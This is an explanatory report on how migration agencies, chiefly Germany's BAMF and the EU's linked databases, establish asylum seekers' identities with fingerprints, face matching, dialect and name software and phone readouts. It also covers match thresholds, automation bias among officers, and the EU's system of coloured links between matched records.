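# Identity management systems in migration agencies and automated support for officers' decisions

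## What identity systems do in a migration agency

An identity management system is the set of linked tools and databases that a migration agency uses to establish who a person is and keep that identity consistent across its files. It typically holds fingerprints, face images, and the results of document checks and searches in other databases. In some countries it also holds data from the person's phone or an analysis of how the person speaks. All of this goes into a case file. An officer reads the file and makes the decision. Here, "officer" means the official who decides the case or acts on it, whatever their job title.

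Identity systems are important in asylum cases because many applicants arrive without papers. *Identity management*, a public account by Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF), explains that people who flee cannot always take their documents with them, and that many countries of origin have no integrated passport and registration system. *Automating Immigration and Asylum* (Ozkul, 2023) reports that agencies in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Denmark and the UK extracted phone data. It also describes a Dutch tool for detecting document fraud and several British tools that sort people or applications by risk.

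### One applicant's file

Karim, an invented applicant, is a thirty-year-old man who says he comes from Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria and has no passport. Border guards apprehend him after he crosses the land border into Greece. The European Union's Eurodac Regulation requires them to take fingerprints and a face image from anyone aged six or over in his position. They must send these within 72 hours to Eurodac, the database in which European states record asylum seekers and irregular migrants, along with his names, any aliases, nationality and date of birth. If he had an identity document, they would also send a scan of it and an indication of its authenticity. *New Eurodac enters operation*, by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the database, reports that the earlier version could not process faces and that the new one started work in June 2026.

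Some weeks later Karim asks for asylum in Germany. Staff photograph and fingerprint him again and store the data in the Central Register of Foreigners, which several public authorities can access (Riemer, Rau and Schalast, *Registration of the asylum application*, 2026). A Eurodac search finds the Greek record. This hit, a database result that the system reports as a possible or certain match, is relevant to which country should examine his claim, but not to whether he needs protection. Suppose Germany examines the claim.

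The next step is to search the register itself, visa records and police databases. BAMF's *Identitätsfeststellung* (2024), the office's internal instruction on establishing identity, separates results marked "same" from results marked "similar". Staff add a "same" result to the file. A "similar" result goes to the officer, who must compare the entries and record a reasoned conclusion. Karim's search produces one "similar" entry, a man with nearly the same name and the same year of birth who registered in another city, and the officer concludes that this is someone else. The officer must repeat the check immediately before the interview and, if the decision comes much later, again before issuing it, in case new information has come in.

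Karim's checks would have been shorter if he had a visa record. When a search shows that a European state has issued the applicant a visa, BAMF reasons that an embassy has already checked a valid passport. It therefore treats the applicant's identity and nationality as sufficiently clear, and staff skip the name, speech and phone tools.

Karim types his name on an Arabic keyboard. Software converts it into Latin letters by uniform rules and shows how common the name is in Syria and other countries. He hands in a birth certificate, and document examiners find signs of alteration. He speaks into a telephone, and a program estimates which language or dialect he used, and with what probability. It ranks Iraqi Arabic as most likely, although most Syrians speak Levantine dialects. Staff also copy data from his phone, and software produces a report on the countries he called most, the languages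 he wrote in, where his contacts are and where the phone has been. The officer cannot read that report until a lawyer qualified to serve as a judge has agreed that the case requires it. In the background, software compares his face with the photographs in the central register to check whether he has registered before under another name.

The officer has to raise any inconsistencies in the interview, so Karim gets the chance to explain the dialect result that pointed to Iraq and the altered certificate. He has a good answer on the dialect, since people along the Syrian Euphrates speak much like their neighbours in Iraq. The officer records whether the name, speech and phone reports support his account, and then bases the decision on all the evidence.

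The German tools produce only evidence about identity and origin. In another agency, the file might also contain a recommendation, which is a system output that proposes a finding, a priority or an action in a particular case.

### Scores, thresholds and hits

If Karim had owned a passport, staff could have verified his identity by comparing his face with the passport photograph. Verification is a one-to-one check that a person matches the identity they claim. Because he had no passport, staff could only try to identify him, which is a one-to-many search for a person among all the records in a database. The US Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) makes the same distinction, giving unlocking a phone as an example of verification and investigative work as a common use of identification.

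Both use the same calculation, which the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) breaks into three steps for faces. A program finds the face in an image, turns it into a list of numbers called a template, and compares two templates to produce a similarity score, often on a scale from 0 to 1. The output is a score rather than a yes or no because two photographs of the same face never match exactly the way a correct password does. Light, expression, head position and camera noise all vary.

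To get from a score to a hit, someone has to choose a threshold. The system reports a hit when the score *s* reaches the threshold *t*, and reports nothing when it falls short. It can go wrong by linking two different people, a false match, or by failing to link two records of the same person, a false non-match. The two error rates are:

- false match rate = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given two different people)
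- false non-match rate = P(*s* < *t*, given the same person)

Raising the threshold *t* can remove hits but never adds any, so the false match rate never rises and the false non-match rate never falls. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that as *t* increases, the false match rate tends to 0 and the false non-match rate tends to 1.

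An invented example shows the tradeoff between false matches and false non-matches. Suppose a search compares Karim's new photograph with three stored ones. His own from last month scores 0.93, his brother's scores 0.78, and a blurred one of Karim from ten years ago scores 0.66. With the threshold at 0.60, the search returns all three, and the brother's is a false match. At 0.85, it excludes the brother's photograph but also misses Karim's old one, which is a false non-match. At 0.70, it makes both errors. No threshold gets all three right, because the brother's photograph scores higher than Karim's old one. A better algorithm or better photographs might reverse that order. The National Academies list changes in appearance and loss of detail among the reasons why two images of one person score low, and report that even the most accurate algorithms perform somewhat differently across demographic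 groups.

A one-to-many search also has a setting for the number of top matches to return, according to the National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute. If an agency asks for ten candidates and sets a very low threshold, the officer will see ten faces even when the person being searched for is not in the database. The top match is then the stranger who looks most like that person, and a larger database is likely to contain a closer lookalike.

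Which mistake is worse depends on how the system is used. A false match may attach another man's rejected claim or police alert to Karim's file, but an officer can review the match and reject it. A false non-match lets someone use a second identity, and the officer never sees the missed match.

### What the software contributes to a decision

Software in a migration agency may report a match, contradict a claim, sort a case or recommend an action. These functions leave officers quite different opportunities to use their own judgment.

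When a system reports a match, the officer or a specialist can compare the two records. *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), the former Eurodac law, required a trained expert in the receiving country to check each fingerprint result immediately. BAMF's rule on "similar" entries also requires a check, with a written note as proof.

A contradiction is harder to check. The dialect report on Karim gives a probability that fits poorly with his story, but it does not link him to any record, and the officer has no second voice sample to compare with the first. The officer can only ask him about the conflict. BAMF therefore uses the interview to resolve such conflicts and describes the name analysis as an indication without evidential force.

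Sorting affects who looks at a case, when, and how closely. Ozkul lists British systems that assess marriages, categorise applications to the scheme for resident EU citizens, and prioritise irregular migrants. An officer may be able to move a case to another category after reading it, but the order of the queue has already affected when that happens, and officers may never closely read a case assigned to light scrutiny.

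A recommendation appears to leave the most room for the officer's judgment, since the officer can accept or reject it, but much depends on how much effort rejecting it takes. If accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a written justification, a busy officer has a reason to accept that is unrelated to the merits of the case. Sorting cases can also have the effect of a recommendation in practice. An officer may well read a "high risk" label as advice to refuse, even though it is not formally a recommendation.

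### Following advice and departing from it

An override is an officer's decision that departs from the recommendation or sets a hit aside. Karim's officer overrides a hit by concluding that the man in the other city is someone else. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the officer's decision follows the recommendation. It is ambiguous on its own, since a rate of 98 per cent could mean that the advice is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

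Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, or to miss what the system did not flag. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. An officer who took the Iraqi result as settled and never asked Karim about it would risk an error of commission. An officer would make an error of omission if the face search returned nothing and they took this as proof that Karim had never registered before, overlooking an old letter in the file that mentions an earlier claim. A safeguard against one kind of error may not prevent the other. For example, a rule that officers must justify accepting a hit would not prevent this error of omission, because the search returned no hit.

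Selective adherence means following automated advice mainly when it fits what one already believes about a group. An officer who suspects that many self-declared Syrians are really Iraqis might immediately accept the dialect report against Karim, then dismiss a report that supports the next Syrian applicant. Such an officer overrides the software often enough that the overall agreement rate looks acceptable, even though the errors fall on one group. An agency that checks only for automation bias, which would appear as too much trust in the software across all cases, will miss this pattern.

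### Why agencies adopt the systems, and why critics worry

Above all, agencies want to detect false and multiple identities. BAMF says some people conceal their identity to hide a criminal or extremist background or to improve their chances of protection. According to Euractiv's *Eurodac-Daten stellen die EU-Migrationsvorschriften auf die Probe*, Eurodac revealed more than 210,000 cases in 2025 in which an asylum seeker was already registered in another EU country. DW's *Germany to fingerprint refugees to fight fraud* (2017) quotes Jutta Cordt, then head of BAMF, as saying that cross-checking fingerprints with the security authorities made it possible to "rule out multiple identities". No matching threshold can rule them out completely, because some pairs of records from the same person will score below it, but cross-checking fingerprints is still better than comparing names by eye.

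Political embarrassment also played a part. When BAMF unveiled the tools, The African Courier reported that the government's refugee commissioner, Frank-Jürgen Weise, said they would have exposed Franco A., a German soldier who had posed as a Syrian refugee, because his French was not the kind people speak in Damascus. But anyone in the interview room could have noticed without the software that a supposed Syrian was speaking French.

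The other official aims are speed and consistency, which can benefit applicants. A single spelling rule for Arabic names prevents mix-ups between files. An older instruction, BAMF's *Sprachbiometrie*, presents speech analysis as a way to help make applicants' statements credible and decisions more valid. A report that supports their account can help applicants who tell the truth but have no papers.

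Critics doubt both the tools and how officers use them. Ozkul warns of bias, discrimination and machine error in a field where the people affected struggle to obtain a remedy and often do not know that software played any role. Riemer and colleagues report that NGOs and opposition parties in Germany have attacked the dialect software as inaccurate for some varieties of Arabic. Scheel studies the German tools as "digital devices of truth production", meaning that they help to make what counts as the truth about an applicant's origin. BAMF replies that its guidelines require officers to treat a dialect result only as an indication, to weigh it with all the other evidence, and never to grant or refuse protection on that basis alone. This is a fair description of the rule, but the concern about over-reliance depends on whether tired officers with full calendars follow it, which is an empirical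 question.

The evidence comes from several kinds of sources, each with its own limits. Laws and official instructions set out what officers must and may do, but not what they do in practice. Accuracy tests measure how often a matching tool errs on a known set of images or fingerprints, which may be of better quality than those an agency collects. Controlled experiments can show that advice changes decisions, because the researcher varies the advice and keeps the case the same. However, the participants are often not migration officers, and their answers don't affect real applicants. Records and interviews from working offices come closest to practice, but records of how often officers agree with a tool seldom show which was right, and officers may not notice or admit their own habits. Agencies that evaluate their own tools have access that outsiders lack, but they also have an interest in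 the result. Courts and regulators can compel disclosure and test a practice against the law, but the cases they see are those that someone brought to them.

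## The German asylum office's tools, from its own instructions

BAMF uses the name Integrated Identity Management for the register searches, document checks and four software tools from Karim's case. Karim's officer followed BAMF's internal instruction of February 2024, which the transparency platform FragDenStaat hosts online. BAMF wrote the instruction for the people who operate the system, so it specifies the number of each form and the wording of each tick box.

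The instruction sets out what BAMF permits and what it expects staff to record. According to the instruction, procedures differed between offices in February 2024. Some units already had a new application for releasing phone reports, while the rest used the older procedure. The government's answers to parliamentary questions give figures on how often staff used most of the tools, and they show that practice with phones has since come to differ greatly from the 2024 text.

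### The register check and the visa rule

Another agency, the Federal Office of Administration, carries out the automated register check for BAMF. It searches the central register of foreigners and the national visa file by name, alias and sometimes passport data; the European Visa Information System (VIS) by fingerprint; and a police list of wanted objects by passport data. Staff must also search the Schengen Information System, the shared European database of alerts on people and objects. A fingerprint hit in the VIS is stronger evidence that a record belongs to the applicant than a name hit, because different people can share a name.

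The Federal Office of Administration assigns the labels "same" and "similar", in some cases after its staff have reviewed the results by hand. A "same" result goes into BAMF's file based on that label. For data protection reasons, the officer's note on "similar" results may identify the entries only by their number in the list. This keeps a stranger's details out of Karim's file, but anyone who later wants to check the officer's comparison has to go back to the register.

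The check runs again whenever someone changes the applicant's register entry, so officers have to look at it more than once. If something new turns up after the officer has drawn up the decision, he or she must consider amending it.

A visa hit has the greatest effect. The VIS stores Schengen visa applicants' personal and biometric data for five years. BAMF trusts the embassy's passport check and treats the details on an issued visa as authoritative. If the asylum applicant gives different details, registration staff enter the visa details as the main identity in the file when they accept the application, before the applicant has had an interview.

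The reasoning relies on fingerprints to link the applicant to the visa record, and on the embassy's passport check to link that record to a legal identity. The second link is weaker. BAMF warns in its rules on documents that even original papers can carry a false identity, and someone fleeing a government might well have travelled on a passport in another name.

BAMF still has some checks. Staff send any identity documents for examination and compare the passport in hand with the one used for the visa. In some categories of case they must request the visa application papers, and in others an officer with a specific suspicion can request them by giving written reasons. But authorities are only required to keep the papers from a Schengen visa application for two years, so when a visa is three or four years old, the hit is still in the database but the papers that could correct it are usually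 gone.

### Reading out a phone

Under the 2024 instruction, BAMF may read data from an applicant's phone or tablet if the applicant has no valid passport, passport substitute or other suitable proof of identity, or if the papers look manipulated. Other suitable proof normally means a state-issued document with a photograph, such as a driving licence or military pass. An expired passport does not exempt the applicant at this stage.

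BAMF's *Auslesen mobiler Datenträger* (2024), a companion instruction for registration staff, sets out that applicants are legally required to hand over their device and its access data on request. Staff cannot take a phone by force, but they must warn anyone who refuses that BAMF may discontinue the case or, after examining its substance, reject the application.

The procedure then runs as follows:

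1. Registration staff check whether the applicant has already given identity papers to another German authority. If that authority has confirmed a valid document as genuine, they return the phone unread.
2. Otherwise they connect the phone to a dedicated computer, normally with the applicant present. Software copies the data and compiles a report.
3. The software places the data and the report in a sealed store, which BAMF calls a data vault. The officer cannot open it.
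4. Before the interview, the officer considers whether the rest of the file settles the applicant's identity and nationality. If it does, the officer orders deletion. If it doesn't, the officer requests the report.
5. A fully qualified lawyer reviews the request and either releases the report into the case file or has the report and the data deleted.
6. The officer uses the report in the interview and afterwards records one of three outcomes: the report supports the applicant's statements, it does not support them, or it contains no usable findings.

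As worded, step 4 of the instruction has officers request the report when they consider it unnecessary and delete it when they consider it necessary. This is almost certainly a drafting error, since the lawyer's part of the procedure makes sense only if the conditions are reversed. Staff presumably work around it.

The software copies much more than the officer sees. *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the federal government's November 2023 answer to a parliamentary question, states that the readout excludes video and audio files but takes text messages, pictures and emails where it can. The vault keeps the raw data apart from the pictures. A few administrators can open it for maintenance or to supply data to a court. The report is a summary. Besides the countries, languages and locations in Karim's report, it covers browsing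 data and account names, such as the one for Google apps, and lists contacts by country without naming them. Copying can also fail altogether. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2019), a German civil rights organisation, put the failure rate at about a quarter in the early years.

#### The lawyer's test

The lawyer first asks whether identity and nationality are still unclear, and then whether a milder means could settle them. BAMF defines a milder means as one that is equally suitable but intrudes less on the applicant's rights. An expired passport qualifies unless it shows signs of forgery. A birth or marriage certificate may qualify on the same condition, so Karim's altered birth certificate would not have prevented release. Court judgments and newspaper articles usually don't qualify, because they name a person without showing that the applicant is that person. The lawyer must also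 consider any results from the other tools that are already in the file.

Whether officials apply this test properly is disputed. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) supported a warning to BAMF over one readout in a submission to the federal data protection commissioner, arguing that milder means had been available.

BAMF does not count the interview as a milder means. Members of parliament from Die Linke objected that well-aimed questions might make a phone readout unnecessary. The federal government replied that the legislature had intended staff to read out phones at registration, and that waiting until after the interview would sometimes make a second interview necessary. The government did not dispute that an interview could often settle the matter.

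The timing of the lawyer's review has also changed. In February 2023, Germany's highest administrative court ruled that "evaluating" a device includes reading it out (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Voraussetzungen der Auswertung digitaler Datenträger im Asylverfahren*, 2023). By that November, a lawyer had to approve each case twice, before staff asked for the access data and again before release. The February 2024 instruction rests on a version of the Asylum Act that regulates readout and evaluation separately. It drops the first approval for people who apply in person but keeps it for people who apply in writing, possibly as a remnant of the older text. For someone like Karim, the software therefore copied the phone before the lawyer considered whether anyone needed the data.

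### Recognising a dialect

BAMF's dialect software, the Dialect Identification Assistant (DIAS), is for applicants aged 14 or over who have no valid identity papers or whose account of their origin is in doubt. They must also speak, or claim to speak, a language the software covers: Dari, Persian or one of five broad varieties of Arabic (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Iraqi, Levantine and Gulf). *Where Are You Really From?* (Juliane Beck, Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes how the software works and reports that BAMF stopped using it for Pashto in April 2023.

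A member of staff dials an internal number, and the applicant describes a picture over the telephone in their mother tongue for two to three minutes. The software reduces the recording to a compact set of numbers that capture how the person pronounces and produces speech sounds (i-vector analysis), counts how often each sound occurs, and examines sentence structure. It then compares the results with a statistical model of each language or dialect. BAMF built the models from its own recordings and material bought mainly from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. The comparison runs on licensed commercial speech software.

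The output is a set of probabilities, and Beck gives the example of 85 per cent Gulf Arabic, 10 per cent Levantine and 5 per cent Maghrebi. If the speech fits none of the models, the report reads "other language" or "other dialect". The probabilities refer to dialects, not countries. People speak Levantine Arabic in Lebanon and Jordan as well as Syria, so the officer still has to infer a nationality from the dialect.

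Registration staff import the speech report straight into the file, without a lawyer having to release it, and the officer reads it while preparing the interview. BAMF warns that officers cannot rank the results by any general rule and must explore ambiguous ones with the applicant. Afterwards, the DIAS form gives the officer only two boxes, "supports" and "does not support". Unlike the phone form, it has no box for findings that are no use, although an officer would want one when the result is an uncertain split between two neighbouring dialects.

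The German government reported 29,632 uses of DIAS in 2022 and 22,947 in the first half of 2023. Officers ticked "supports" in 78 per cent of cases in 2022 and 81 per cent in early 2023. The government cautioned that staff enter these results by hand, and it declined to give absolute numbers. If officers ticked a box every time, about 6,500 people in 2022 had a report that did not support their account. The figures do not measure how many of them had told the truth. BAMF puts the software's recognition rate for Arabic dialects at 85 to 87 per cent in its own tests, but results on recordings of known origin may not carry over to disputed cases.

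BAMF can commission a language and text analysis from an outside specialist, but only if considerable doubt remains after a full interview and a final assessment of all the tools. It reserves these analyses for exceptional cases, such as offenders, people in detention, cases with security concerns, and cases where a court has issued an order. The head of the unit must approve each one. When asked whether applicants could demand such an analysis, BAMF (2022) answered that the office may commission one if doubts about origin remain.

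The expert's report has more direct consequences than a DIAS result. If the report assigns the applicant to another country clearly, or with high or predominant probability, the officer must change the country of origin on file before deciding. If the report's result is uncertain and well-founded doubts persist, the officer must change the entry to a code for unclear nationality. With DIAS, officers must instead use their own judgment about the result, and most applicants will only be tested with DIAS.

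### Comparing photographs

The photograph assistant, LiBiAs, runs for every asylum seeker whose photograph is in BAMF's system, including children, people with a visa hit, and people who have a passport and are not under suspicion. It compares new photographs with the stored ones every day. In 2023 the German government said the stored photographs were those in BAMF's own case system, but the 2024 instruction refers to the central register of foreigners. Either BAMF widened the search in between or one of the descriptions is imprecise.

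The comparison is meant to catch people whom fingerprint checks miss. Some applicants have no usable prints, some children are too young to give them, and staff sometimes make mistakes when taking them. The government presents the comparison partly as a protection for applicants, since it can reveal that staff have mixed up two people's data. That is reasonable, because a person whose record contains someone else's fingerprints could have serious trouble proving it.

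Possible matches go to a central contact point for asylum data. If its staff find a genuine multiple application, they inform the unit handling the case. The officer receives only matches that the contact point has already accepted, and has no reason to know how many it rejected. BAMF's rules for officers do not include the similarity threshold or the test that the contact point applies.

LiBiAs affects more people than any of the office's other tools, but there is the least public evidence about its performance. When members of parliament asked how many duplicates it had found, how many of these had been missed by fingerprinting, and how often it was wrong, the government replied that it keeps no such figures. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well it works.

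### Transcribing a name

The name tool, TraLitA, standardises the Latin spelling of Arabic names and estimates the country of origin, but the quality of these two functions differs greatly. Staff use it when an applicant from an Arabic-speaking country has no document that shows a Latin spelling. If the applicant cannot read and write Arabic script, the interpreter types the name. The conversion may fail if the name is Kurdish or Persian, in which case the software produces no report.

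The conversion follows international rules for modern standard Arabic. Officers can adopt the resulting spelling, adopt it as an alternative, or reject it, but BAMF says rejection should remain the exception. This is sensible for a spelling, since an officer who chose a different one would recreate the mix-ups the tool is meant to prevent.

The country estimate is based on about a billion names and how often they occur in Arabic-speaking countries. The software produces a standard sentence, for example that a name is rare in Syria but more common in Libya, Algeria and Morocco. The officer can record that this supports the applicant's account, that it does not, that verification is impossible, or that there is no indication. When members of parliament asked how the software makes its estimate, the German federal government declined to explain, citing the developer's intellectual property.

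The results suggest that the estimate often does not help. Staff used the tool 27,385 times in 2022. Officers recorded that it supported the applicant in 26 per cent of cases and did not in 25 per cent. In the other 49 per cent, they could not draw a conclusion from it. The shares were almost the same in the first half of 2023, at 24, 27 and 49 per cent of 16,654 uses.

One problem is that an applicant's likely origin depends on how many applicants come from each country, as well as on how common the applicant's name is there. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a name is three times as common in Iraq as in Syria, and that of every 100 people who apply as Syrians, 95 are Syrian and 5 are Iraqi. For every 95 Syrians with the name, one would then expect 5 × 3 = 15 Iraqis with it, so the chance that an applicant with this name is Syrian is 95 / (95 + 15), or about 86 per cent. The software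 would correctly report that the name is more common in Iraq, but an officer who concluded from this that the applicant was probably Iraqi would usually be wrong.

### What an override means here

It is easy to recognise when an officer overrides a register hit, but the speech, phone and name reports contain no recommendation that an officer could accept or reject. The officer decides how much weight the reports deserve, but must ask the applicant about any contradiction, as in Karim's interview.

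This duty is a safeguard, but it applies only when the report contradicts the applicant. The officer must then ask questions and hear the applicant's answer. A report that supports the applicant's claim may be equally wrong, but it creates no such duty. For example, someone who had grown up in Lebanon and claimed to be Syrian could expect a Levantine result, which would seem to support the claim, and the officer would have no instruction to check it further.

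When putting a contradiction to the applicant in the interview, the officer may refer directly and specifically to the phone report but need not hand it over. Karim could explain why he often called a number in Iraq, but without the report he would find it harder to notice that the language analysis covered only a handful of messages, or that most of the location data dated from before he bought the phone second-hand.

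The written decision normally leaves out the phone report, because BAMF reasons that the officer can rely on what was said in the interview, where the report came up. An officer who needs to cite the report may do so only when assessing identity and nationality. This has some merit, because the decision rests on statements that the applicant had a chance to correct, and private data stay out of a document that several authorities may read. But it also makes the software's influence hard to trace. A decision might state that the applicant gave evasive answers about contacts in Iraq without mentioning that a report had prompted the questions. Releasing the report places it in the case file, so a lawyer who inspects the file may find it, but would have to know to look for it.

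The tick boxes do not show overrides either. If Karim's officer had accepted his explanation of the Iraqi result, the officer would still have had to tick "does not support", because the report did not support Karim. An officer who disbelieved him would have ticked the same box. The government's figure of 22 per cent for 2022 therefore mixes cases where officers followed the software with cases where they overrode it. To calculate an agreement rate, BAMF would have to compare each report with the nationality on which the officer based the decision, and the government's answers contain no such comparison.

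BAMF specifies which evidence takes precedence in one situation. If a passport or passport substitute proves the applicant's identity after the interview, the officer must base the decision on the details in that document alone, even if the phone report suggested otherwise. The report still stays in the file because its release was lawful at the time. BAMF deletes it with the rest of the file, no later than ten years after the case has finally closed.

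BAMF designed another tool to let officers disagree with its results. This assistance system for security reports, in use since 2022, is separate from BAMF's identity management. It searches interview transcripts for possible evidence of serious crime, terrorism or war crimes. The software looks for key terms, extracts the surrounding sentences, and uses a language model to classify each extract as relevant or not. The officer receives an email, opens the full transcript with the extracts highlighted, and rates each one. The possible ratings include "helpful but not reportable", and the officer can also mark passages that the software missed. A central unit reviews every report before it goes to the security authorities.

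This lets officers correct errors of both commission and omission, provided they read the whole transcript and not just the highlighted parts. BAMF can also track how many of the documents processed by the software led to a report. When asked about automation bias, the German government pointed to training and this two-stage review. It could not give an error rate, and it conceded that applicants do not learn that AI has analysed their interview.

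### Use, cost and changes since 2024

Phone readouts have fallen sharply. BAMF's software produced 6,486 phone reports in 2022 and 9,625 in the first half of 2023 alone. In 2025 staff read out 576 devices, according to Bundesregierung's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026), an answer to parliament from March. Missing papers were as common as before. The same answer lists 74,089 first-time applicants without a passport, passport substitute or identity card, 65.4 per cent of the total. The table is labelled as covering adults, but its total of 113,236 equals all first applications that year, including 50,866 from minors, so the share for adults may differ. On these figures, BAMF read out fewer than one device per hundred applicants without papers.

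This is because BAMF now reads out phones only in individual cases, which the officer selects. Under the 2024 instruction, registration staff were to start the process for almost everyone without suitable papers, so the instruction is out of date on this point. If Karim applied today, BAMF probably wouldn't read out his phone.

Officers requested the report for 330 of the 576 readouts, and BAMF evaluated 324 of those. Lawyers therefore seem to have blocked very few requests, though the government does not explain the other six. This might mean that officers ask only when they have good grounds, or that lawyers review the requests lightly. Officers did not request the other 246 reports, which is harder to explain if they had picked the phones themselves. Some readouts may date from before the change, and in other cases papers may have turned up in time. The government gave no figures on what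 the reports showed.

BAMF argues that confirming an identity is as useful as disproving one. That is a fair answer to critics who count only exposed lies, but it would be more persuasive with a count of the confirmations. The journalist Deana Mrkaja (2025) judged in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* that the office's digital tools as a whole cost a great deal and produce few results.

The cost of phone readouts is hard to establish. When members of parliament asked about it, the federal government took the question to be about the extra cost of complying with the 2023 judgment, and answered that there was none. It did give a staffing figure of 11.2 full-time posts, based on 2022 data. If that figure covers every step, and a post means about 1,600 working hours a year, each of the 6,486 reports took nearly three hours of staff time on average. That may explain why the government now calls the process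 resource-intensive.

The larger sums are going to other systems. Bundesregierung's *IT-Umstellung in Verbindung mit der Umsetzung der GEAS-Reform* (2026), an answer from April 2026, puts the budget for adapting BAMF's software to the EU asylum reform of June 2026 at about 18.5 million euros. It lists the case file system and the equipment for recording fingerprints and photographs among the affected systems, but does not name any of the four identity tools. The reform could still change how officers use those tools, because it requires BAMF to make audio recordings of interviews. There should now be a record of how an officer put a dialect result or a phone report to the applicant.

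DIAS has changed little. According to Beck's article for Verfassungsblog, it supported the same languages in June 2026 as those listed in the 2024 instruction. BAMF last checked the quality of its training data in 2023 and has bought no new training recordings. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated the software in 2024, but the results have not been published.

New legislation may matter more than new software. A bill from the Bundesregierung (2026) would have the central register store information on how the authorities clarified a foreigner's identity, which would make an officer's conclusion visible well beyond the asylum case. The interior ministry has also drafted a law on the use of AI in migration administration, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2026).

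## How the European Union's shared databases match identities

Karim's Eurodac hit came from one database, but the European Union is now connecting Eurodac to its other border and migration databases so that a new record in one triggers a search of the others. *Regulation (EU) 2019/817* (2019) covers borders and visas, and its companion, *Regulation (EU) 2019/818* (2019), covers police cooperation, asylum and migration.

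The legislators' reason was that false or mistaken identity data could go unnoticed in one system because nobody compared it with the data in another. BAMF could already search visa records by fingerprint, although such a search covers only one applicant and one system at a time. The recitals' claim that there was no way to make such a comparison is therefore slightly too strong.

The main systems are:

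- The Entry/Exit System (EES) records when non-EU nationals on short stays cross the external border, and when border guards refuse them entry.
- The Visa Information System (VIS) holds visa applications.
- Eurodac covers asylum seekers and irregular migrants.
- The Schengen Information System (SIS) holds alerts, including entry bans.
- The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen travellers who need no visa before they set off.

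A sixth system, ECRIS-TCN, will show which member states hold records of a non-EU national's criminal convictions. ETIAS had not started by December 2026, and the detector meant to link records across the systems does not appear to have started either. Both have detailed rules, but there is no record yet of how officers apply them.

### The shared components

A search portal lets an officer query all the systems, plus Europol data and two Interpol databases, with one request. It returns only the data that the officer's authority is allowed to see.

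The shared biometric matching service stores templates of fingerprints and faces, each with a reference to the system and record it came from. It checks the quality of the fingerprints or image before accepting a template, and it leaves out palm prints and DNA. ETIAS contributes no templates because its applicants only fill in a form.

The common identity repository holds identity data, including names, dates of birth, nationalities, passport details and the original fingerprints and face images. It has one file for each person recorded in any of the systems except SIS. Where national law allows, police may search the repository with fingerprints they take on the spot if a person has no credible papers or refuses to cooperate. They may not normally do this with children under 12.

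The multiple-identity detector stores links between records. Each link has a colour, a date and the name of the authority responsible for checking it, and lasts only while at least two systems hold the linked data. The detector only compares records in different systems, so if a man registers twice in Eurodac under different names, Eurodac's own search has to detect the duplicate.

### One traveller with two spellings

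Blerta Gashi, an invented traveller from Kosovo, needed a visa for a trip to Austria in 2023. The consulate took her fingerprints and typed her surname as "Gasi". Citizens of Kosovo have since gained visa-free travel, so on her next trip a border guard registers her in the EES under the name in her passport. Once the detector is running, this will happen:

1. The new EES file starts the detector.
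2. The matching service compares her fingerprints with the templates it holds and finds the ones from 2023.
3. The search portal looks for records with matching names, dates of birth and other personal details, and separately for records with the same passport.
4. The detector links the EES record to the visa record and compares the personal details in the two.
5. "Gashi" and "Gasi" differ by one letter, which counts as similar. The detector creates a white link, meaning that both records belong to one person, and the repository puts them in one file.

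No official has looked at the link, and Blerta won't be told about it, because the regulation requires written notice of a white link only after a manual check. This is convenient for her, since a typing error at a consulate no longer delays her at the airport.

Now suppose she married after 2023 and her new passport has the surname "Krasniqi". The fingerprints still match but the surnames are not similar, so the detector creates a yellow link, which a person must check. The border guard must begin the check in her presence, let her explain, and take her explanation into account. If she shows a marriage certificate, the guard can turn the link white. If the guard concludes that she has used a false identity, the link becomes red.

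A green link records that two sets of data belong to different people, and is mainly useful for namesakes. A man who shares his name and date of birth with someone under an entry ban may have to explain himself at every border. Once an official has compared the fingerprints and created a green link, the next border guard can see that he is not the banned person. This use is the best argument that the detector will help honest travellers as well as catch dishonest ones.

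| Link | Meaning | Who creates it | Who can see it | What the person learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | The data conflict and nobody has checked them yet | The detector | The authority responsible for the check | At the border, the guard must hear the person |
| White | One person, with a legitimate explanation for any difference | The detector, or an official after a check | Authorities with access to both systems | Written notice, but only after a manual check |
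| Green | Two different people | An official after a check | Authorities with access to both systems, if their search matched both records | The regulation requires no notice |
| Red | Someone is using an identity or a travel document without justification | An official after a check | Any authority with access to at least one of the systems | Written notice, unless security or an investigation prevents it |

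An official cannot create a green link between two records that share a fingerprint, because the regulation allows green only if the biometric data differ or one of the systems holds none. For a yellow link with matching fingerprints, the regulation lists only white and red as outcomes, and both mean that the records belong to one person. An official who suspects a false match, or suspects that a consulate filed one person's prints under another's name, therefore has to treat the link itself as an error. The regulation has rules for correcting white, green and red links but does not explain how to correct a yellow one. The recitals call biometric data "unique and therefore much more reliable" than names. The comparison is right, but no matching system is free of false matches.

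### Who checks a yellow link, and by when

The authority that added the new data usually has to do the check. This is the border authority for a new EES file, the visa authority for a new visa application, ETIAS staff for a travel authorisation and, for a new SIS alert, the SIRENE Bureau, the national office that handles these alerts. The recitals contain the same principle for the systems in general, so a yellow link resulting from a new Eurodac record should go to the authority that registered the person.

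Sensitive alerts are an exception. If the link leads to an alert on a person wanted for arrest, a missing person, someone a court is looking for, or someone under discreet surveillance, the SIRENE Bureau of the country that issued the alert checks the link. The border guard or visa officer may have no right to know that the alert exists.

Officials must check every yellow link "without delay". The only fixed time limit applies at the border, where they must do so within 12 hours of the link's creation, "where possible". They are required to begin the check in the person's presence only for EES files. In other procedures, such as visa applications, the recitals recommend this where possible. A visa applicant may therefore get a red link without first having a chance to mention a marriage.

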